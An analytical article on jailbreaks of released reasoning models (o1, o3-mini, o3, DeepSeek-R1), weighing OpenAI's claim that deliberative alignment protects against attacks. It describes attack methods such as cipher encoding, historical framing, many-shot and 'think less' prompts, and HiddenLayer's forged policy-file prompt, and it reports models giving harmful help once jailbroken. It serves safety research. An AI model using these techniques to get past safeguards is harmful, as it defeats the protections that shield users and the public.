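# Public jailbreaks of released reasoning models, from o1 and o3 to DeepSeek-R1

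## Reasoning models, jailbreaks and the claim that deliberation protects

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought, working through the problem before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training reinforces whatever led to good answers, such as trying a second strategy or catching a mistake. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced the approach to a wide public in September 2024. In *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, OpenAI (2024) argued that a model applies its safety rules more effectively when it can reason about them while handling a request. On one of the company's hardest tests of resistance to manipulation, o1-preview scored 84 out of 100 and the older GPT-4o scored 22. Outside researchers, amateur testers and the developers themselves have since attacked o1 and its successors, and their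 published results provide evidence about how far OpenAI's claim holds.

### The models

| Model | Developer | Release | Feature that matters for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | First of the series |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | Users see only a summary of the chain of thought |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | Downloadable; chain of thought visible |
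| o3-mini | OpenAI | 31 January 2025 | Adjustable reasoning effort |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | Separate monitor for biological risk |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, previewed o3 on 20 December 2024, according to TechTarget, so public discussion of the model began months before anyone outside the company could buy access to it. According to a note on OpenAI's release announcement, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), both models are no longer available in ChatGPT and are deprecated for developers.

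DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, displayed the reasoning steps in its preview of R1, whereas OpenAI hid them in its own models, as the news article *Reasoning Revealed* noted at the time. With the full release, DeepSeek (2025) also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Testers can therefore run this open-weight model on a private machine, without the filter that DeepSeek places around its own service.

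A model uses more computation on an answer when its chain of thought is longer. Researchers call this inference-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. Developers can set o3-mini's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, an option OpenAI (2025) introduced so that they could trade speed against accuracy. Safety researchers can use the same setting to vary how much the model deliberates without changing its weights.

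### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one fixed prompt or method that works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain, so whoever finds it can pass it on to people with no skill. A semi-universal jailbreak works on many requests or on several models but needs some adapting each time. An attack transfers when it was found on one target and also works on another, which may be a different company's model or the same model at a different level of reasoning effort.

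The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a response judged harmful within a stated number of attempts. Allowing more attempts can raise the rate a great deal. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 25 attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.96^{25}$, or about 64 per cent. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent and the true figure could be higher.

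The measured success rate also depends on how attacks are judged. OpenAI opened a near-final o3-mini to public attack on a competition site run by the security company Gray Swan. According to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, an attack counted only if the response triggered two automatic checks (OpenAI, 2025). One was OpenAI's general moderation tool, and the other looked for complete, actionable steps or for harmful content. A looser judge would have produced a higher rate from the same conversations.

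Developers of jailbreaks often reported success rates near 100 per cent, but Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that the usual evaluation methods overstated what the attacks had achieved, compared with human judgement. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it complies with the request but gives a useless answer. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, combines forbidden requests for specific harmful information with an automatic grader that scores how useful each response would be to someone who wanted that information.

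OpenAI adopted StrongREJECT for its own tests, with a summary score called goodness@0.1. For each forbidden request, the tester applies every jailbreak in the collection and averages the safety scores of the worst tenth of the responses. The final score is the mean of these averages over all requests. This corresponds to an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best for each request, and it is much harsher than an average over all jailbreaks.

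HarmBench is the other collection that recurs in public tests. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced it with a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 language models, which earlier work had tested under incompatible conditions. Its requests cover subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Some stand alone, and others come with a realistic context. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) considers the contextual requests important because such framing substantially raises the success of jailbreaks. A HarmBench percentage therefore depends on which requests the tester used, as well as on the attack and the model.

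### Adversarial training and the set of known attacks

Before reasoning models, the best available defence was adversarial training, which means training a model on examples of the attacks it is meant to resist. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI paper, set out its logic by comparing two objectives. Ordinary training looks for a model $f$ that makes the fewest and smallest errors on average:

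$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct output, $D$ the distribution from which training examples come, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows as the model's output departs from $y$. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\left[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathcal{L}(f(t(x)),y)\right]$$

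The opponent may apply any transformation $t$ from a set $\mathcal{T}$, as long as the correct output stays the same. For jailbreaks, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal, and $t$ is a disguise for the request. The inner maximization finds the disguise that works best against the current model, and the outer minimization adjusts the model until even that disguise has little effect.

This takes a lot of compute, since every training step includes a search for the worst attack. A more serious problem is that developers must specify $\mathcal{T}$, the set of disguises, before training starts, and the objective doesn't guarantee protection against disguises outside it. They can use safety rules to decide whether a particular prompt is still a request to refuse, but nobody has an efficient way to search all the prompts of that kind that an attacker might invent. Zaremba and colleagues compared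 the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against known attacks and attackers then find others. They also quoted the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said the whole field had produced "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

### Deliberative alignment, step by step

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI described an alternative called deliberative alignment. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributed the weakness of earlier models to two causes. The models had to answer at once, with no time to think about a doubtful request. They also never saw the safety rules and had to infer them from examples of good and bad answers, which developers had labelled using the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and then trains it to reason about them.

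1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model for helpfulness only, with no safety data.
2. It gathers prompts that raise safety questions and sorts them by category. To each prompt it adds the text of the rules for that category, and the model writes a chain of thought and an answer with the rules in view.
3. A judge model, which can also see the rules, scores these completions, and OpenAI filters out the bad ones.
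4. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts. Each training example now consists of the bare request, a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and an answer that follows them.
5. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce that chain of thought and answer from the bare request. Because the rules no longer stand in the prompt, it has to learn their content.
6. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts, and a reward model with access to the rules grades the results.

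No human writes or labels the completions, so the method is easy to extend. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* explains that OpenAI selects for good chains of thought during fine-tuning but avoids doing so during reinforcement learning, the final stage. A model graded on its reasoning might learn to write reasoning just to get a good grade.

OpenAI published one example of the method, in which a user asked how a pornographic website could take payments that the police could not trace. The user wrote the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and added instructions meant to make the model answer without revealing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message letter by letter and turned to OpenAI's policy. It considered that running such a site might be legal but identified the wish to evade the police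 as the problem, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused.

Under adversarial training, a developer who wanted this result would include ciphers in $\mathcal{T}$. Deliberation is attractive because, in OpenAI's account, the refusal came instead from o1's general ability to read the cipher, recall the rule and see that it applied. However, a single example chosen by the developer is weak evidence, and ROT13 is a very old trick. It also hides only the wording of a request, so the criminal purpose was explicit once o1 had decoded the message.

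Some requests hide their purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, also from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two versions of a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, both asking for the same information. o3 worked out the figures and supplied them when the wording was neutral, but cited its policy and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide by a request's apparent intent, and the neutral version showed no harmful intent for deliberation to find. For GPT-5, OpenAI kept most of the training procedure but changed what the final stage rewards. Each answer receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, so an answer that clearly breaks the rules gets a reward of zero however innocent the question looked.

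### The claim in two forms

OpenAI's hope that deliberation would protect models from jailbreaks can be stated in a weak or a strong form, and the two need different evidence. Let $p(t,c)$ be the probability that an attack $t$ succeeds against a model that uses an amount $c$ of computation to answer.

The weak form of the claim is that deliberation makes attacks harder. For most attacks, $p(t,c)$ falls as $c$ grows, so an attacker needs more attempts, more skill or more computation. Zaremba and colleagues defended this version, acknowledging that their models could be broken and claiming only that more inference-time compute improved robustness across a variety of settings and attacks.

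The strong form of the claim is that deliberation removes the need to anticipate attacks. If so, $p(t,c)$ is close to zero even for attacks that no developer has thought of, and the set $\mathcal{T}$ no longer matters. Zaremba and colleagues came close to this view when they said they were especially heartened by gains that did not "require anticipating the set of potential attacks", but they left open whether an attacker's success tends to zero in every setting. OpenAI was also cautious later, when it rebuilt its safety training data for o3 and added new refusal prompts in areas including jailbreaks. It would have had less reason to do this if it had trusted the strong form.

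A single universal jailbreak refutes the strong form if it is found after release and works while the model reasons at full length. The weak form could still be true, because the attack may have taken far longer to find than it would have on an older model. To test the weak form, a researcher has to compare how much effort attacks take, or how often they succeed, on the model and on a similar one that deliberates less.

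Tests with familiar attacks can support the weak form of the claim but provide little evidence about the strong form. In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) described its four jailbreak evaluations as measures of robustness to "known jailbreaks", drawn from ChatGPT traffic, public sources, human testers and StrongREJECT. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the method worked well for this purpose, but he expected new jailbreaks aimed at o1's chain of thought because people had designed the existing ones against models that do not deliberate.

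A jailbreak can also succeed without a failure of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues listed four conditions for a safe response under attack. The model must be able to separate instructions from other text in its input, safety rules must specify what is allowed, the model must know those rules, and it must be able to apply them to cases unlike those in its training. They argued that more inference-time compute helps the model apply the rules, but their experiments did not address the other three conditions. They compared the model to a judge and the rules to the law, where extra time makes for a better judge but does not close a loophole in the law. The neutral pyrotechnics question looks like such a loophole.

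### Reasoning, safety training and filters

A public test usually evaluates a whole product, in which at least three things can stop an attack. The model may reason its way to a refusal, its safety training may make it refuse with little help from the chain of thought, or a separate program that filters requests or responses may block the exchange regardless of what the model decided. OpenAI used all three together. Its system card for o1 lists deliberative alignment alongside refusal training and moderation models carried over from earlier systems. For o3, the company added a second reasoning model that monitors conversations for biological risk, and reported that this monitor flagged about 99 per cent of the risky conversations in a human testing campaign. That figure does not measure how often o3 itself would have refused.

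If the downloaded DeepSeek-R1 model complies with a harmful request, that may be only weak evidence against deliberation as a defence. The release announcement describes large-scale reinforcement learning for mathematics, code and reasoning, but mentions no training in safety rules, so the model may have complied because it had few rules to deliberate about.

Researchers can separate the three parts by changing one and holding the others fixed. Zaremba and colleagues varied inference-time compute on the same models, which isolates the effect of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model resembling o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3, that differed only in their safety training. Running the same test with the filter on and then off measures the filter's effect. Outsiders can seldom do all of this with a closed model. They can adjust o3-mini's reasoning effort, but they cannot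 replace its safety training or switch off OpenAI's monitoring. Anyone who runs R1 privately can leave out the filter and retrain the model, but has no version trained by OpenAI's method for comparison.

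## OpenAI's own attacks on o1

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI knew what its models had trained on and could set how long they reasoned. In late 2024 and January 2025, it published several attacks on o1 and related models, which supplied much of the early evidence that deliberation protects a model. This protection looks strongest against known jailbreaks and on artificial tasks with clear rules, and weaker where a person or program could invent new attacks to get the model to answer real harmful requests.

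### Known jailbreaks and fresh ones

The system card for o1 covers plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks. On the harder of its two sets of plain requests, OpenAI found that o1 avoided an unsafe answer 92 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process. o1 answered 94 per cent of these and GPT-4o 92 per cent, so o1 did not get its higher safety score by refusing everything that sounded dangerous.

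OpenAI charted the scores on the four collections of known jailbreaks and wrote that the o1 family "significantly improves upon GPT-4o", especially on StrongREJECT. In its work on deliberative alignment, OpenAI added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to the StrongREJECT comparison. The o1 models were better at combining resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless questions. Zvi had expected a smaller gain but thought the result made sense, because a model could detect most jailbreaks in circulation just by considering whether the text looked like one.

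It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from reasoning, because GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in their use of a chain of thought. OpenAI's summary of deliberative alignment describes the training requests only as prompts sorted by safety category, so it is unclear how many were jailbreaks. If many resembled the jailbreaks in the tests, o1's scores partly reflect ordinary adversarial training. OpenAI did study what each stage of training contributed. According to the paper's introduction, which the Chinese-language post *LLMs之o3* reproduces, supervising the chain of thought gave the model a strong starting point, and reinforcement learning then refined its reasoning about safety. But both stages are safety training, so comparing them can't separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer.

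OpenAI also let the public attack o1 on Gray Swan's competition site. For violent and self-harm content, an attempt counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation tool scored the response at 0.8 or more. Gray Swan used its own classifiers to judge the malicious code.

| Share of submitted attempts that succeeded | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 6% | about 3.5% |
| Harmful response to image and text | 5% | about 4% |
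| Malicious code | 5% | about 6% |

o1's large advantage over GPT-4o disappeared when people invented the attacks. After reviewing the data, OpenAI attributed this to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once an attacker had got past its refusals, so that more of them crossed the severity threshold. This is plausible, and it fits the code results, where o1 did slightly better. OpenAI could have confirmed it by publishing how often each model refused, but it gave only the combined rate. Even if the explanation is right, o1 has a real drawback, since it gives more than GPT-4o to an attacker who gets past its refusals.

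o1 did better than GPT-4o in a second test with human attackers. Members of OpenAI's red-teaming network talked to both models side by side, without knowing which was which, and OpenAI kept the conversations in which at least one response seemed unsafe. The testers rated o1 safer in 60 per cent of these and GPT-4o safer in 28 per cent, with ties in the rest. When they rated GPT-4o safer, one common reason was again that o1 had added significantly more detail to dangerous advice. OpenAI noted in the web edition of the card that these human tests used a slightly earlier version of o1 than the tests with known jailbreaks, but described the later changes as incremental.

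o1 also resisted a narrower kind of trickery. OpenAI set up each model as a mathematics tutor, with instructions not to reveal the answer, and had the user try to extract it. With the instruction in the system message, which ranks above the user's messages, GPT-4o kept the secret in 33 per cent of cases and o1 in 95 per cent. OpenAI had trained o1 on examples of conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions, so this gain too mixes reasoning with preparation for a known type of attack. In one related test o1 did worse. The system message told the model never to output a certain phrase, and a developer's message tried to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o held out 82 per cent of the time and o1 only 70 per cent.

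### Encoded and non-English requests

Ciphers and foreign languages are a good test of whether safety training generalizes, because earlier models failed it for a well-understood reason. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called the problem mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken* (2023). A large model learns to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain text, from its general training text. Its safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural, so the model follows encoded instructions that it would refuse in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) traced the same problem in other languages to models learning many languages in general training but receiving safety training mostly in English.

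A chain of thought could close this gap. If a model first decodes or translates a request into ordinary English, it can then apply its safety training, which covers requests in that form. In one OpenAI example, o1 deciphers a ROT13 message and then refuses.

OpenAI reported that deliberative alignment gave "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training. In its public summary, the company gave no figures for this and did not name the scenarios. Supporting the strong form of the claim would require training a model without encoded or foreign-language safety examples, then attacking it with encoded and foreign-language prompts. If the model had seen such examples in training, high scores would show only that the training worked.

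Later results on languages are encouraging but inconclusive. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured how models from several developers responded to harmful prompts in English, in translation and in versions adapted to local settings. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI released, gave unsafe help in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer in every condition, but it also refused more harmless requests than any other model tested. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a similarly low rate of unsafe help, so the result does not show an advantage specific to OpenAI's method. Another model from the GPT-OSS family judged the responses, and its standards for what is safe might overlap with the tested model's.

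### More reasoning against stronger attacks

Zaremba and colleagues ran the most informative of OpenAI's experiments. They tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, keeping each model fixed while varying how much reasoning effort they asked for, and did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. This avoids much of the difficulty of comparing o1 with GPT-4o. Any jailbreaks in the models' earlier safety training would affect every level of effort, so a fall in attack success from one level to the next has to come from the extra computation.

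They also varied the attacker's effort, which gave them a grid of results for each task. Most of the tasks were artificial. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Such attacks would not be profitable, but their success is easy to judge because each problem has one right answer and each attack has one target.

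One of the attacks was many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model already doing what the attacker wants. The length of this text is the measure of the attacker's effort. Longer attacks worked better, but for any fixed length the success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, though, the attack failed at very low levels of compute, succeeded more often as compute rose, and then failed again. It probably failed at very low compute because the model had too little time to work out what the attacker wanted.

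Other attacks produced a similar pattern:

- An automated attacker, which saw descriptions of its failures and could try up to 25 times, had less success on the mathematics problems when the model reasoned for longer.
- Instructions hidden in a web page tried to make a model output a set word instead of answering a question. More reasoning reduced their success to zero in most settings.
- Attackers with access to the model's weights skipped words altogether and optimized the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model. More reasoning helped on nearly all tasks, but enough of these vectors still defeated the model at the levels of compute tested.

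The phrase "tends to zero" applies to an attacker whose effort stays fixed. Zaremba and colleagues found that more attacker effort raised the success rate again, and they did not work out how much extra reasoning a defender needs to offset a given increase in attacker effort. An attacker who can keep increasing their effort may therefore keep up with a defender who adds more reasoning.

OpenAI's researchers also considered the objection that what they called safety was only greater capability. Their image experiments partly support this objection, since longer reasoning improved the recognition of ordinary pictures as well as pictures altered to deceive. They replied that more capable models do not usually do better on datasets like theirs. Earlier research had found that models with more training compute tended to be less robust on jailbreak benchmarks, so an improvement from inference-time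 compute is new.

### Attacks on the amount of reasoning

If longer reasoning protects a model, an attacker may try to shorten it. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with a "think less" attack, which added 64 examples of compliance to a prompt that human testers had found to reduce reasoning. On o1-mini, the attack sharply reduced the compute spent and, in many settings, worked much better than the ordinary many-shot attack. o1-preview was much more resistant, though the researchers thought another prompt might have worked on it. Developers can watch for this attack because an unusually short chain of thought is easy to flag. In most cases, the paper's other attacks did not shorten the reasoning, so they worked in some other way.

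At every requested level of effort except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often, on average, in the 5 per cent of cases where the model used the most compute on reasoning than in cases with typical use. OpenAI called this "nerd sniping" and suggested that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. The long reasoning may not have caused the failures, since a confusing attack could both lengthen the reasoning and defeat it. Either way, a higher setting helps on average but not in every conversation, and a developer can't treat a long chain of thought as evidence that the model has been careful.

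### What goodness@0.1 measures

For real harmful requests, Zaremba and colleagues first used a fixed set of attacks, combining each of 60 StrongREJECT requests that violated OpenAI's policies with 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers. They scored the results with goodness@0.1, which counts only the worst tenth of responses to each request.

Suppose there are only two requests. On request A, 31 of the 35 jailbreaks lead to a perfectly safe response with a score of 1, and the other four lead to scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The ordinary average is $32.2/35 = 0.92$, which looks reassuring. A tenth of 35 is 3.5, so round up and take the worst four responses. Their average is

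$$\frac{0+0.2+0.4+0.6}{4}=0.3.$$

If all 35 jailbreaks fail on request B, its score is 1. The model's goodness@0.1 is then $(0.3+1)/2=0.65$, whereas the ordinary average over both requests is 0.96.

By this measure, robustness rose almost continuously as the models reasoned for longer. This is good evidence for the weak form of OpenAI's claim, but little evidence for the strong form, because all 35 jailbreaks were already public. The score can also be fairly high when a universal jailbreak exists. If one of the 35 jailbreaks works on every request and the other 34 always fail, an attacker who knows the one that works will succeed every time, but the worst four scores for each request are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so goodness@0.1 is 0.75.

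### Misuse requests and the automated attacker

The results changed when Zaremba and colleagues kept the harmful requests but let an automated attacker invent the jailbreaks. The attacker, a smaller reasoning model, had up to 25 attempts to find wording that would obtain information relevant to a harmful request, and it learned from each failure. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that longer reasoning helped the target model resist.

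OpenAI's researchers attributed this to the grader counting answers that the model's policies allow as successful attacks. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent from the request. In their published example, a question about hiding plans for self-harm became a general question about privacy technology, which o1's policies allow it to answer informatively. The StrongREJECT grader, however, compared that answer with the original request, rated it relevant and recorded a successful attack.

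Other experiments in the paper partly check this. Longer reasoning did reduce the success of the same type of attacker when it tried to make the models break a set of OpenAI's rules chosen for being unambiguous, so the attacker was not simply too strong for reasoning to matter. Many-shot attacks on misuse requests provide similar evidence. They succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on the original requests but up to 25 per cent when the researchers rephrased the requests in the past tense. Some of the supposed successes were harmless. In one, the model described how people had plagiarized academic work in earlier years, and the researchers found nothing illegal in the answer.

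These checks make the explanation credible, but they don't show how many of the automated attacker's successes it accounts for. OpenAI could have asked judges who knew its policies to regrade the successful responses, then plotted the remaining violations against compute. Zaremba and colleagues reported no such count, and they noted that even human evaluators often disagreed about these cases. The explanation also matters less to someone worried about misuse than to someone studying the model's reasoning, because an attacker may get the same information from an innocent rewording as from the harmful request.

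The paper's four conditions for a safe response explain the contrast between the two kinds of task. The mathematics tasks largely meet the first three, because markers set off the untrusted text and the prompt contains a clear rule. The remaining condition is applying the rule, and more reasoning helps with that. With dual-use requests, the problem is that the rules themselves permit an answer that may still be useful for harm. Zaremba and colleagues said they had no "foolproof" solution even for applying the rules.

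### Forty human attackers

The trial with human attackers avoided the disagreement over grading because expert judges evaluated the results against OpenAI's policies. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of inference-time compute, seeking erotic, extremist, illicit or self-harm content. The red-teamers did not know which level they were attacking, and OpenAI randomized the order and rotated people between batches. They continued until they had 20 different successful prompts for each level. OpenAI then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels, so it tested every level with 80 prompts found at the others.

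The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages, assuming that attempts are independent and that each has a chance of success equal to one divided by the average number of attempts.

| Compute level | Average attempts per success | Prompts from other levels that worked | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 36% | 99% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 30% | 95% |
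| 3 | 15.6 | 21% | 96% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 20% | 96% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 19% | 90% |

An attacker with 50 attempts has a $1-(1-1/11.0)^{50}\approx 0.99$ chance of succeeding at least once at the lowest reasoning level, and a $1-(1-1/22.6)^{50}\approx 0.90$ chance at the highest. More reasoning doubled the average number of attempts per success, which again supports the weak form of the claim, but it did little to stop an attacker who could try 50 times. To regain a 99 per cent chance at the highest level, the attacker would need about 102 attempts, which could often be made in an afternoon.

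The assumption of independence is rough and could err in either direction. The red-teamers learned from their failures and could target whatever content proved easiest within a category, whereas a person who wants one particular piece of information has no such choice. But OpenAI wanted diverse prompts, which stopped the testers from repeating a trick that had already worked. Differences in skill between testers also matter, because an average can combine experts who succeed quickly with others who seldom succeed.

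The samples are also small, with only 20 successes per level. Assuming independent attempts, the standard error is about 2.3 attempts at the lowest level and 4.9 at the highest. The gap between those levels is roughly twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The three middle levels are indistinguishable, as are the top three on prompts from other levels. Most of the protection against prompts from other levels was present by level 3, and further reasoning added almost nothing.

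Still, at the highest level, a borrowed prompt, one that had worked elsewhere, succeeded 19 per cent of the time, against about 4 per cent for a fresh attempt. This does not help an attacker working alone, who would need around 60 attempts per success to find enough prompts at the lowest level and carry them over. An attacker can benefit if other people have already found and published working prompts. By the same rough calculation, ten borrowed prompts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, nearly as good as 50 fresh attempts. Each prompt in the trial sought particular content, so a borrower might obtain forbidden content they had no use for, whereas a universal jailbreak would let them ask for whatever they wanted.

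## Universal jailbreaks of closed reasoning models after release

Outside testers could attack OpenAI's reasoning models as soon as the company released them, but only through its own service. They could send prompts and read answers, but they couldn't see the full chain of thought and often didn't know which safeguard had stopped them. For the first few months, most public evidence came from posts and screenshots. Government and commercial testers later measured how much time or money a jailbreak took. By then, developers had put filters around many of their models.

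### Posts, screenshots and a database

The best-known community jailbreaker goes by Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny reported having started about nine months before the interview, with no previous jailbreaking experience. Pliny also posted on X about jailbreaking o1. In *The jailbreak seems to expose a way of forcing the AI*, Pascal asked ChatGPT to interpret these posts and their images. According to ChatGPT's interpretation, altered spelling had got the model to engage with restricted content, and Pliny was angry at being locked out of the o1 models. This is very weak evidence, because a chatbot's reading of a screenshot cannot establish what o1 wrote, whether it was accurate, or whether the trick worked on a second request.

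Even a genuine screenshot can't establish an attack success rate, which is the fraction of attempts that succeed. It can show that one attempt worked, but not how many others worked or how many failed first.

The early jailbreak of o3-mini is better documented. OpenAI said at the model's release that deliberative alignment had made it as resistant to known jailbreaks as the best models. Nelson reports in *Researcher Outsmarts, Jailbreaks OpenAI's New o3-mini* that less than a week later, Eran Shimony, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, got the model to explain how to attack a Windows process that manages passwords. Shimony hid the purpose of the request by claiming historical interest, and posted screenshots of the exchange on LinkedIn.

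OpenAI told Nelson that Shimony may have performed a successful jailbreak, but noted that the answer was only pseudocode, contained nothing new, and resembled information on the open web. Those points are relevant to how much harm the answer could do, but they don't explain why a model trained to reason about OpenAI's rules gave it. Nelson thought the model's chain of thought had gone wrong, which is possible but hard to check from outside.

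Shimony's account also gives some support to the weak form of OpenAI's claim, that deliberation makes attacks harder. People on Reddit had been failing to jailbreak the model, and Shimony had expected to fail too. Most of the classic attacks did not work, and Shimony judged the model "a bit more robust" than GPT-4. Shimony suggested training the model on more of the malicious prompts that defeat it, which is again adversarial training, or adding an external classifier to catch them before they reach it. Shimony guessed that a classifier would stop roughly 95 per cent of attempts, but offered no test of this.

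This was one answer to one request, so it was not a universal jailbreak. Shimony had also found that tricks that worked on one company's models often failed on another's. OpenAI's models were vulnerable to social manipulation in plain language. A method of disguising harmful words worked well on Meta's Llama but not at all on OpenAI's models or Claude.

Bounty programmes pay people for jailbreaks and check the submissions, which makes their records more reliable than posts. One such programme, 0DIN, publishes a page for each model, and its *LLM Security Rankings* describes the scores as based on real attack attempts and researcher-validated exploits. 0DIN's *GPT-o1 preview* lists 8 vulnerabilities and a risk of 1.5 per cent, and *GPT-o1 mini* lists 7 and 1.3 per cent. *GPT-o3 mini-high*, which covers o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, lists 123 vulnerabilities and a risk of 22.8 per cent.

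Dividing each count by its percentage gives between 533 and 539, so the risk figure appears to be the share of a common catalogue of about 540 jailbreaks. If so, a jailbreak that nobody tried on o1-preview may count in its favour as much as one that failed. The figures therefore do not establish that o3-mini was fifteen times as easy to break. All three pages list jailbreaks that 0DIN labels as working on multiple models, which is some evidence of transfer.

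### HiddenLayer's reusable prompt

On 24 April 2025, the security company HiddenLayer published *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which reported that one reusable prompt format had obtained harmful content from 21 models made by eight developers. The content concerned mass violence, self-harm, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

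The prompt imitated a software policy file and also used role-play and encoded text. McCauley and colleagues attributed its success to how developers train models on instructions and policies, which leads models to treat text that looks like policy as genuine. A model that does this fails the first of Zaremba and colleagues' four conditions for a safe response, which is that it can tell instructions from other text. Longer deliberation may not help much once a model has accepted a forged rule.

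| Models | Number tested | Needed changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 3 | Yes, described as minor |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | No |
| All others | 17 | No |

All three models in the table that needed changes were among the four reasoning models. If three of the 21 models were drawn at random, all three would be reasoning models in only 4 of 1,330 possible draws, or 0.3 per cent. Counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason before answering if the user chooses, as a fifth reasoning model would raise the figure to 0.75 per cent. McCauley and colleagues thought the more advanced reasoning models seemed "better aligned and slightly more resilient". A variant of the attack that extracted developers' hidden instructions also did not transfer to these models.

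But the three resistant models were also recent products of two companies that invest heavily in safety training. The jailbreak needed no changes to work on R1, which reasons at length but whose release announcement mentioned no training in safety rules. So the difference in resistance could come from reasoning about rules, the rules themselves, or newer safety training.

HiddenLayer's prompt may have been a universal jailbreak on many of the models, but it was at best semi-universal against o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it needed changes. HiddenLayer made those changes in the part of the prompt that carried the harmful request, and did not report whether the changed version worked on other requests. If an attacker has to reword the prompt for each new request, the attack still takes some skill.

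HiddenLayer's report did not measure a success rate for any model. McCauley and colleagues marked the attack as effective or not, without giving a standard set of requests, a number of attempts or a rule for judging the answers. They showed example responses from seven of the 21 models, including o1, o3-mini and R1. They did not report checking whether the instructions in the responses were correct, which matters because Souly and colleagues had found that jailbreaks often make a model's answers less useful. Unlike most people who post screenshots of jailbreaks, HiddenLayer published enough detail for others to repeat the attack. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to 'Policy Puppetry' Prompt Injection Attack* spread the finding, but it relied on the company's account and included no independent test.

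HiddenLayer also had a commercial reason to present the result dramatically. Its researchers concluded that language models are "incapable of truly self-monitoring" and need additional security tools, such as the company's own platform. A list of successful attacks without success rates cannot support such a general conclusion. But it casts serious doubt on the strong form of OpenAI's claim, since the attack was new and o1 failed to recognize it after modest changes.

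It is unclear whether HiddenLayer tested models alone or models behind filters. Its list uses product names such as "ChatGPT o1" and includes Microsoft's Copilot, a complete service. Any filters that were running did not stop the displayed examples. HiddenLayer did not specify whether it tested R1 through DeepSeek's service or on a downloaded copy.

The list does not include o3, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that o3 avoided unsafe output on every jailbreak collected from human testers and on 97 per cent of the StrongREJECT cases. OpenAI described these results as roughly on par with o1's, and the attacks were again known ones. HiddenLayer bypassed o1 even though it had scored 97 per cent on the human-sourced set.

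### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

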